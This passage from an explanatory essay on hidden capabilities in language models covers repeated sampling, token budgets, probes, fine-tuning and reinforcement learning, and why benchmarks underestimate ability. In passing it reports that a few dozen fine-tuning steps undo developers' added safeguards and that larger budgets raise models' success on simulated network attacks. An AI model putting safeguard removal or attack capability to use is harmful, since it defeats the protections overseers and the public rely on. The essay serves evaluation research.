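The gap was large, but the abilities behind it were known. OpenAI already used both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so the official test had underestimated the performance ordinary customers could get.

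### Many attempts at the same task

A user can also simply ask again. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others, *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A tester who tries such a task ten times will probably see ten failures and conclude that the model can't do it.

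The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model averages 1% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance of solving each task, it will solve about 63 of them when given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves one task and never solves the others, it will still solve only one after 100 attempts at each. The average is the same in both cases, so testers need to repeat individual tasks to tell which case applies.

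More attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one succeeded. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, could discard any program that failed the example tests supplied with each problem. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts, although the larger version took about 100 times as much computing to train.

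When correct answers are rare, even a fairly good checker can approve more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker approves every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Among 100 answers, it will approve about one right answer and five wrong ones, so an approved answer has about a one-in-six chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

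In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much feedback improves models' scores. They let six models submit up to 999 answers to each question, telling the model either whether each answer was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

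Even the lower figure overstates what a user would get, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right. A user without the answer key would have to choose one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

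### Larger token budgets

The same study gave each attempt many more tokens than testers usually allow, and averaged the gains across models:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
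| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models. The gains in programming were small partly because the budgets were already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet every model levelled off within it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

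Models' scores on AISI's computer security tasks rise steeply with the token budget. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size cost more than the last. Even so, an average run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

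AISI also estimates time horizons, which measure the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models could complete security tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours. AISI still uses the lower limit in its regular estimates, although it knows that doing so understates what models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for the tests to yield a time horizon.

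In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Eighteen months of new models therefore made much more difference than ten times the tokens, though anyone who can pay for more tokens can use them immediately.

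All these security results come from AISI's and Irregular's own tasks. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it can't tell how much its harness contributed and how much the models did.

### Facts that a model recognizes but doesn't state

More attempts help little if the right answer almost never comes up. If a model produces it once in a million tries, 1,000 attempts have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The model may still hold information that would identify the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found such information in three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

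"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" used about 1,700 questions on who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote books. For each question, the study collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the true answer if it was missing. It then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

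Some of these methods used only the model's outputs, such as the probability it gave to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer was right. The researchers compared these with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal calculations. They trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned the test answers itself.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 strongly favoured "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it sometimes answered "Volvo". Its answer probabilities ranked only three of eight pairs of answers correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

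Across the three models, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Turning this into better answers is harder. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they made sure the true answer was on the list, which a real user couldn't do. Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing one, so a high ranking doesn't mean the model knows the fact as a person would. Gekhman and colleagues tested only small models because the method takes so much computing.

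Testers can still use one of the findings without access to a model's internals. In every setting, asking the model whether a proposed answer was true revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely it was to give that answer itself. So a model that can't name a fact may be able to confirm it for someone who has a list of candidates.

### Is the gap shrinking?

In a 2025 forum debate, people who believed that current models had a large overhang argued mainly from history. Users discovered most of what GPT-3 could do after its release. Companies now move on to the next model before anyone has studied the last one thoroughly. Three years of experiments will presumably teach people to do things with today's models that nobody can yet describe. On this view, it isn't reassuring that critics can't think of an example, because they couldn't have thought of one in 2020 either.

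Their opponents replied that developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning that trains models to use their abilities, so an outsider should have less left to find with a clever prompt. (Whether this training reveals abilities or creates them is a separate question, which researchers study partly by comparing pass@k before and after it.) One participant pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on a programming benchmark with only a command line, close to the 74% it scored with more elaborate software. Another thought that vast amounts of inference compute might give a model the abilities of one released 6 to 12 months later, but at an impractical price.

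Experience with prompts supports the second group. Adding one sentence to a prompt once raised a score by 61 points, and models now do what that sentence asked for by default. The security results are harder to reconcile with the group's position. AISI finds that newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a test with a fixed limit misses more of what the newer models can do. An average run costs about $10, which isn't obviously impractical.

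A sceptic proposed testing whether models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used them as well as possible. McFadyen and colleagues came close to this test by giving Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, the same harness and the same large budgets as their successors. The newer models still generally did better, and the two older ones levelled off sooner on FrontierMath. These results fit an objection that Goemans and colleagues consider, that the underlying model still limits what any harness can achieve. They reply that the danger can grow even if the best models stay just as far ahead, because more people gain access to abilities that only the best models used to have. However, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a harness designed for an older model might get more out of it.

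The argument from reinforcement learning is least convincing for tasks that are hard to check, because this kind of training needs a scoring rule. One participant suggested assuming, as a rough bound, that with better elicitation a model could do as well on messy, real-world tasks as it does on the tasks it trained for. But nobody knows how much skill carries over from the training tasks to real-world ones. HealthBench scores barely changed with hundreds of times the usual budget, which could mean that the models had little untapped ability, or that repeated attempts and longer reasoning are poor ways to bring out medical judgement.

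## Does further training reveal a capability or create it?

Suppose a model fails a chemistry test, a developer fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples, and it then passes. The model may have already known the chemistry and needed only to learn what sort of answer the test required, or the examples may have taught it the chemistry. The original model had an overhang only in the first case. Test scores alone can't show which happened, because the scores before and after fine-tuning could be the same in both cases.

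*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether training reveals a capability or creates it matters for safety. If the capability is latent, so that the model has it but doesn't readily show it, somebody with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If they have to teach it to the model, they first need to obtain the information. The answer also affects how we interpret the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which seems to have come mostly from post-training. Experiments so far, mostly on small models, suggest that further training can both reveal capabilities and create them, so it helps to measure how much information the training had to supply.

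### What a hundred numbers can carry

One way to test this is to limit how much the training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) treats elicitation as fine-tuning under a tight limit on information. The researchers trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and compared the result with the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. For example, if the pretrained model scores 30% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, a partly trained model that scores 55% has recovered half the gap.

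Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew. The pattern held across subjects, question formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and also when models had more inference compute.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is about two lines of plain text. Ten thousand parameters hold 20,000 bytes, roughly 3,000 words. The researchers chose the parameters at random. Had they picked the best 100 in a model with 8 billion parameters, the choice itself could have carried about 2,800 more bits about the task. A hundred random parameters can't hold a chemistry course, so if adjusting them makes a model much better at chemistry, most of the chemistry must already have been in the other weights.

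This limits how much new knowledge the training can add, but not how useful that knowledge is. The family's assistant never stored the alarm code, but a single parameter could hold it, because a four-digit code takes only about 13 bits. A few parameters might also be enough to make a trivial change, such as stopping a base model from answering a question with more questions. In that case, half the gap could be mostly a matter of format. "Up to half" describes the best results, so 100 parameters recovered less in other cases.

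### Counting what the examples add

Donoway and colleagues measure the added information in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its penalty on the right answer, −log *p*, the same penalty that log-perplexity averages. After training, they measure the final model's average penalty on new examples of the same kind. The excess description length, or EDL, adds up the differences over all *n* training examples:

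EDL = (sum of the penalties during training) − *n* × (final average penalty on new examples)

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both begin by guessing, with a penalty of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches 0.1 bits after ten examples, so its EDL is at most 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, so its EDL is about 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model had to learn about 50 times as much from the examples.

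EDL doesn't count memorization that doesn't help with new examples. If the answers in the training data are random, a model may memorize them, but it won't predict new ones any better, so its EDL stays close to zero. Learning the answer format shows up as a brief effect early in training, which helps separate it from learning the subject.

Donoway and colleagues support EDL with proofs and toy models, but two of their results are reasons for caution. A single example can sometimes remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data, so a model may learn a lot from only a few examples. EDL also depends on average performance, so skills that apply only to rare inputs add little to it. If a model learned a dangerous procedure that matters in one question out of 10,000, the EDL would barely change.

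### Does reinforcement learning only make right answers more common?

The strongest disagreement is about reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets models solve problems that their base models never could. They compared the share of problems each version solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k), with k up to 1,024.

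In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set:

| Version of the model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
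| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model did far better than the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model caught up, and the trained model solved fewer problems the longer it was trained. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a math contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't extend what it can solve.

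Reinforcement learning plausibly reveals capabilities rather than creating them, because it can strengthen only the answers a model produces, and nearly all of those were already fairly likely to come from the base model. Training on another model's solutions is different. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and it scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

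The results are more mixed than the conclusion. After 150 training steps, the base and trained versions were within about a point of each other at 256 attempts, and the trained one was ahead on MATH500. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model never did. Base models had their clearest leads in other comparisons. For example, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts on a set of science and mathematics problems. That was also the largest model tested, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually produce a model that surpasses its base.

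Newer base models also solve hard problems only occasionally. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports this behaviour in the model it is named after and in two others, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base. AliceAI's developers therefore give base models many attempts at each problem when testing their reasoning.

### Lucky guesses

A model that solves a problem at least once in several hundred attempts may only have guessed the answer. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. A model that could narrow the answer down to 50 candidates and then guessed among them would almost certainly be right at least once in 256 attempts. Lucky guesses may help base models more, because their answers vary more than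 those of models with further training.

Yue and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. They removed AIME questions that the base model could sometimes get right without any reasoning, and saw a similar trend in the remaining 18 of the 30. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME questions, the figures were five of six and four of six, after they set aside one ambiguous case.

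The base model solved one problem about a town of 900 people, some of whom own a diamond ring, golf clubs or a garden spade. It first calculated that a negative number of residents owned everything, wrote that this was impossible, and started again. Its second attempt also failed, but its third reached the right answer, 73, which was plainly more than a guess. The programming results are stronger evidence, because the check covered very few AIME problems and a program is very unlikely to pass every test case by luck. The base models caught up on programming too.

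### Better answers without any training

One right answer among 256 is of little use to someone who can't recognize it. Karan and Du (2025) avoided this problem in *Reasoning with Sampling* by getting a single, better answer from the base model, without training or an answer key.

The method favours whole answers to which the base model gives a high probability. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (the fourth, in the main tests), which makes likely answers much more likely relative to the rest. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. Beginning A leads to one solution, which has a probability of 40%, and beginning B leads to two, which have a probability of 30% each. Ordinary sampling chooses B 60% of the time. With the fourth power, A's share is 0.4⁴ ÷ (0.4⁴ + 2 × 0.3⁴), or about 61%. Lowering the model's "temperature", the usual way to make it less random,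 sharpens each choice of token separately. It would use only B's combined probability of 60%, and so choose B about 84% of the time.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. The procedure keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the model assigns a higher probability. After ten such rounds, the model adds another block.

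With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were close to those of reinforcement learning:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature, a setting that many programs let users change, accounted for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. The full procedure used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

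This is good evidence that much of what this model gained from reinforcement learning was already there, but weaker evidence that sampling can replace such training in general. Karan and Du's most striking result came from a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 73.2% on HumanEval with sampling and 13.4% with reinforcement learning. But Phi scored 21.3% without either method, so the reinforcement learning, which used only mathematics problems, had made it worse at programming. Later refinements of the sampling method haven't been tested much more widely. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) compares its own version with three others from the same year, on the same three small models.

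### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion using an artificial task. Their model first learned individual functions that change a string of letters. One might reverse the string and another repeat its last letter, so applying both to "cat" would give "tac" and then "tacc". After reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, the model could handle pairs it hadn't seen together, and also longer chains. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not produce this improvement.

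The model could also apply what it learned to a different task, provided it already knew the individual skills there. This is hard to explain as training only making the model give more often the answers it would have given anyway, because it had no training on combinations in the second task. The model needed practice at combining, since reinforcement learning on single functions made it excellent at those, but it still failed to combine them.

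Yuan and colleagues also argue that the case against reinforcement learning holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well with many attempts. On MATH500, for example, the base model solved 96.2% of the problems in 256 attempts, which left at most 3.8% for the trained model to add. Their objection is weaker for Omni-MATH, where almost a third of the problems were still unsolved.

Work on more realistic problems somewhat supports the idea that models can learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed to solve the next. Training models on pairs of problems also improved their results on chains of three.

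*Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on short calculations, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains only when the fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Models fine-tuned only on separate calculations did not improve, although they had all the necessary skills. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan's result.

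The two studies could be compatible if Yuan's model already combined functions correctly on occasion. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If one attempt in 10,000 is right, a group of eight attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of containing a success, so the model will almost never receive a useful signal. At one success in 20, the chance is about 34%, and learning can start. Neither study establishes whether this explains their different results.

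The base models in these experiments already had the component skills, and training gave them practice at combining those skills. Whether that counts as revealing or creating a capability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

### Capabilities that emerge before prompts can reach them

Models can also acquire a skill during pretraining before any ordinary prompt brings it out. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) showed this in small image generators, where the researchers could control what the model had seen. They trained a model on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and then asked for a small blue circle. To draw one, the model had to treat size and colour as separate properties and combine small with blue, a pairing absent from its training images.

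Early in training, the model responded to the request with something close to one of the combinations it already knew. Later it drew small blue circles correctly. In between, the ordinary request still failed, but Park and colleagues could get the right picture by directly changing the model's internal values. The ability to vary the property had appeared quite suddenly, and the model only later learned to use it in response to a prompt. Models learned a property sooner when it had a larger effect on the images. For example, a stronger contrast between the red and the blue made the model learn colour faster.

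These were toy pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that the pattern extends to other generative models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) later found part of it in small language models from the Pythia family, using ten differently initialized copies of each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task, and the timing depended on chance. This supports sudden emergence but not the claim that a hidden stage comes first.

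Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, come closer to showing hidden progress in a language model. They took copies of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Two copies both scored 3.5% on a set of arithmetic problems, but after the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

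The researchers then rewarded answers at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. They also replaced the questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the working. One copy of the model scored 20.5% on real problems before this training and 68.5% in its best run. When the researchers removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. The training contained no arithmetic, so it can't have taught the model any. It probably reinforced a way of working that the instruction brought out.

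Copies of the model saved early in pretraining hardly improved, even with accurate rewards. Somewhat later copies improved with accurate rewards but little with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains only after the model had entered mid-training, a late stage that uses selected, more task-focused text. The gains from random rewards therefore seem to reveal what earlier training had put into the model. The model was probably not just recalling answers, because the problems were newly generated.

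However, the headline figures overstate the method's typical gain, because they come from the best of as many as 32 runs, and most runs gained much less. In one comparison, two copies trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later copy improved by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one by 2.9. Picking the best of 32 runs also requires a test with correct answers, and that selection can add up to five bits of information that the rewards didn't contain.

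### How much did the training supply?

Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean the highest average performance a model can attain through a stated kind of training, with stated information and a stated budget. This avoids a yes-or-no answer about whether the model already had the skill. It also fits the definition of derivable capability, in which every claim comes with a budget *B*, because *B* can include training.

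Three quantities then need recording: how many examples the training used, how much computing it took, and how much it conveyed about the right answers. The methods in this debate differ enormously in the last of these:

| Method | What it conveyed about right answers | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du's sampling | Nothing | About 9 times the usual tokens for each answer |
| Random rewards (Mao and colleagues) | Nothing through the rewards, but up to 5 bits from choosing the best of 32 runs | 500 updates per run |
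| Training 100 random parameters | At most about 1,600 bits | Light fine-tuning |
| Accurate rewards (Yue and colleagues) | At most 1 bit per attempt, or about 58 kilobytes over 450 steps | About 460,000 attempts |
| Learning from a stronger model's solutions | Complete worked reasoning | Fine-tuning on long texts |

A capability that appears near the top of the table was almost certainly in the original model, while training could have supplied much of one that appears near the bottom. No natural number of bits separates revealing a capability from creating one, so a report that a model "learned" a skill in fine-tuning is not very informative unless it includes these figures.

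Neither the amount of information that further training supplies nor the amount of computing it uses is enough on its own to tell whether the training revealed a capability or created it. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet its untrained network could not already play well. A short fine-tuning run can use little computing and still add a fact the model lacked.

In the biological-weapons experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring out a capability varied widely. A few dozen steps usually undid safeguards that developers had added after training, so it is reasonable to call that capability an overhang. Models trained on filtered data withstood far more fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning text would itself have supplied the facts they lacked, so it is reasonable to call that process teaching.

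Many cases will fall between these two, and the practical question is then who can carry out the training. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, or limit what they train it on. Once the weights are public, almost anyone with a suitable graphics card can run a few dozen training steps, so a developer testing an open-weight model should count whatever such training would bring out as part of the model's overhang.

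## Why do benchmarks and red teams miss it?

Researchers have found many untested abilities by giving models hundreds of attempts, very large token budgets or a round of fine-tuning. Before a release, developers rely mostly on benchmarks and red teams, which are better at confirming abilities than at ruling them out. If a model fails, it may lack the ability, but the question, the settings, the answer key or the person judging the reply may also be at fault.

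### Answers that people already know

Most benchmarks compare a model's answers with a key, so their makers choose questions that people have already answered. Suppose a medical school had written a benchmark in 1985, the year before Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. The school would probably not have included a question about that link. If it had asked which treatments might help patients with Raynaud's, its key would have listed those that doctors used at the time. A model that worked out the link and answered "fish oil" would have lost a mark.

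Benchmark makers can avoid this problem when a program can check answers nobody has seen before. Lean checks the proofs in FrontierMath Erdős, and test cases can check new software. Checking a new drug or legal argument takes an experiment or an expert, which is usually too slow and expensive for a test that developers want to repeat on every model.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists wrong labels among the reasons scores can mislead. If 5% of a key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a later model can score higher only by reproducing some of the key's errors.

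### Recall that passes for derivation

If benchmark questions end up in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination, the model can recite the answers. This inflates scores, and it can also hide differences in what models can work out. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. The first remembers 80 of the answers and works out 10 of the other 20. The second remembers none and works out 90. They get the same score, even though the second can work out 90% of the answers it doesn't remember and the first only half.

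Rewording questions can also shift scores drastically, as it did in studies Kearns cites that paraphrased questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems. He objects to the common habit of reporting a benchmark result as the ability itself, such as calling a good score on a set of mathematics problems "mathematical reasoning ability". This habit also misleads when the score is poor, because people then conclude that the model lacks the ability.

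### Eight trillion combinations

Even a benchmark with perfect questions and a perfect key could cover only a tiny part of what a model might do. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate skills, such as writing a metaphor, balancing a chemical equation or reading a map. The number of ways to choose five of them is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

| Skills combined | Number of combinations |
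|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 |
| 3 | About 166 million |
| 4 | About 41 billion |
| 5 | About 8.25 trillion |

Testing all of the roughly 8.25 trillion five-skill combinations at one per second would take about 260,000 years. A benchmark of 10,000 tasks would cover about one combination in 825 million. Most combinations are probably pointless, but even if only one in a million were useful, that would leave about eight million.

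In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal give a theoretical reason to expect models to manage combinations of skills they have never seen. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. Training text can't contain every combination, but under their assumptions a model that gets better at predicting text must improve at combinations as well as at single skills. The number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles when developers scale it up tenfold.

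Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned this idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They chose 101 language skills that appear in Wikipedia and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks a topic and *k* skills at random. The model must write a text on the topic that uses all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences.

One task asked for a text about duelling that used a metaphor, some everyday physics, a self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism (an inference from what is true of most members of a group to one member). GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who says he is as certain to win as an object is to fall. He reasons that he must be nimble because most duellists of his reputation are, and says that only uneven ground could make him lose. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 fixed this when asked to check it. When the researchers tried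 some four-skill tasks themselves, they took more than seven minutes on average.

GPT-4 graded the texts and the researchers spot-checked its grades. Each model had three tries at each of 100 combinations, and the best try counted. These are the shares that earned full marks:

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
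| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | Not tested |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 28% | 2% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The stricter version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name.

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of GPT-4's successes could have had a model in its training text. In a large public dataset, a given skill appeared in at most about 1.4% of sentences and a given topic in at most 0.22%, and the dataset had at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of examples of any particular five skills together with a particular topic is at most

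0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations could have appeared in the dataset, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. At least two-fifths of its successes were therefore new combinations. With six skills, at most 0.1% could have appeared and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes were new.

The five-skill estimate is fragile because the researchers tested only pairs of skills for independence, and skills such as irony and exaggeration may well cluster in the same kinds of writing. They also had to use a public dataset in place of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't released. The six-skill estimate has a much larger margin for such errors. GPT-4 also graded its own work, and Yu and colleagues saw signs that models give higher grades to models from their own family.

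Skill-Mix also ranked some models very differently from the popular leaderboards. Falcon-180B-Chat and Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above Llama 2 on Hugging Face's leaderboard but were worse than it at combining skills. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained such models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests, though they inferred this from the scores without examining the training data.

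Random sampling solves part of the problem of scale. A sample of 100 combinations estimates GPT-4's five-skill success rate to within about nine percentage points, even when there are trillions of combinations. But a sample that small will probably miss rare cases. If one combination in a million lets a model do something dangerous, a sample of 100 has a 0.01% chance of including one. Skill-Mix also tests only short pieces of writing by models from 2023. Other researchers could make versions for chemistry or programming, but they would need a reliable way to grade the answers.

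### Which model, with which settings?

Prompts, harnesses and token budgets can change a score by tens of points, so a benchmark result describes a model in one set-up. People often report it as a fact about the model, or about AI as a whole. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how often this happens in research on medicine, law, programming, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. It found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested named language models on practical tasks.

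Many papers tested old or weak models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind these models were with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points below the best model publicly available at the time of the test, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about eight points apart.

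The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that researchers ran the tests 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median distance was only 3.52 points.

Even an accurate study of an old model misleads readers who take it as evidence about current AI. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general.

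Missing settings are a more direct cause of overlooked ability, because they leave readers unable to tell what the tested model was allowed to do:

| What the full text should have reported | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

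If a paper finds that a model is poor at legal research but doesn't say whether it could search for cases, the result might reflect the model's reasoning or its lack of access to case law.

Gringras and Salahshoor try to illustrate how much poor settings could lower a model's score. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a programming benchmark and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools and reasoning, which bring it to 9.9%. The example is weak because they estimated six of the nine steps from loosely related comparisons, and the other three also involved switching to an older model.

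The paper didn't repeat any of the studies with better models or settings, so it doesn't show how many of their conclusions would change. The data didn't support its prediction that studies with negative conclusions had used weaker models than studies with positive ones. A language model did most of the reading, and two people coded a sample to check it.

### One run, or the best of many

Even when every setting is reported, a single run is a noisy measure of what a model can do. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines how testing one model once underestimates the achievable result, while picking the best of several noisy results overestimates it.

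They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten attempts at each question:

| Way of counting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% |
| The best model for each question | 88.8% |
| A success in any of ten attempts by any of the 21 models | 95.2% |

The 82% in the paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is the average reduction in errors between the first row and the last, but average accuracy rose by about 13 points. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that the last row assumes a perfect judge who costs nothing. This assumption greatly inflates scores on multiple-choice tests. The models reached 100% on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, but they had 210 attempts at each question, and random guessing would also reach 100% with that many.

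These gains come from pooling 21 models, so they aren't the overhang of any one model. They matter when assessing what a user could do, since people can consult several models about the same problem. A developer that tests only its own model won't see these gains.

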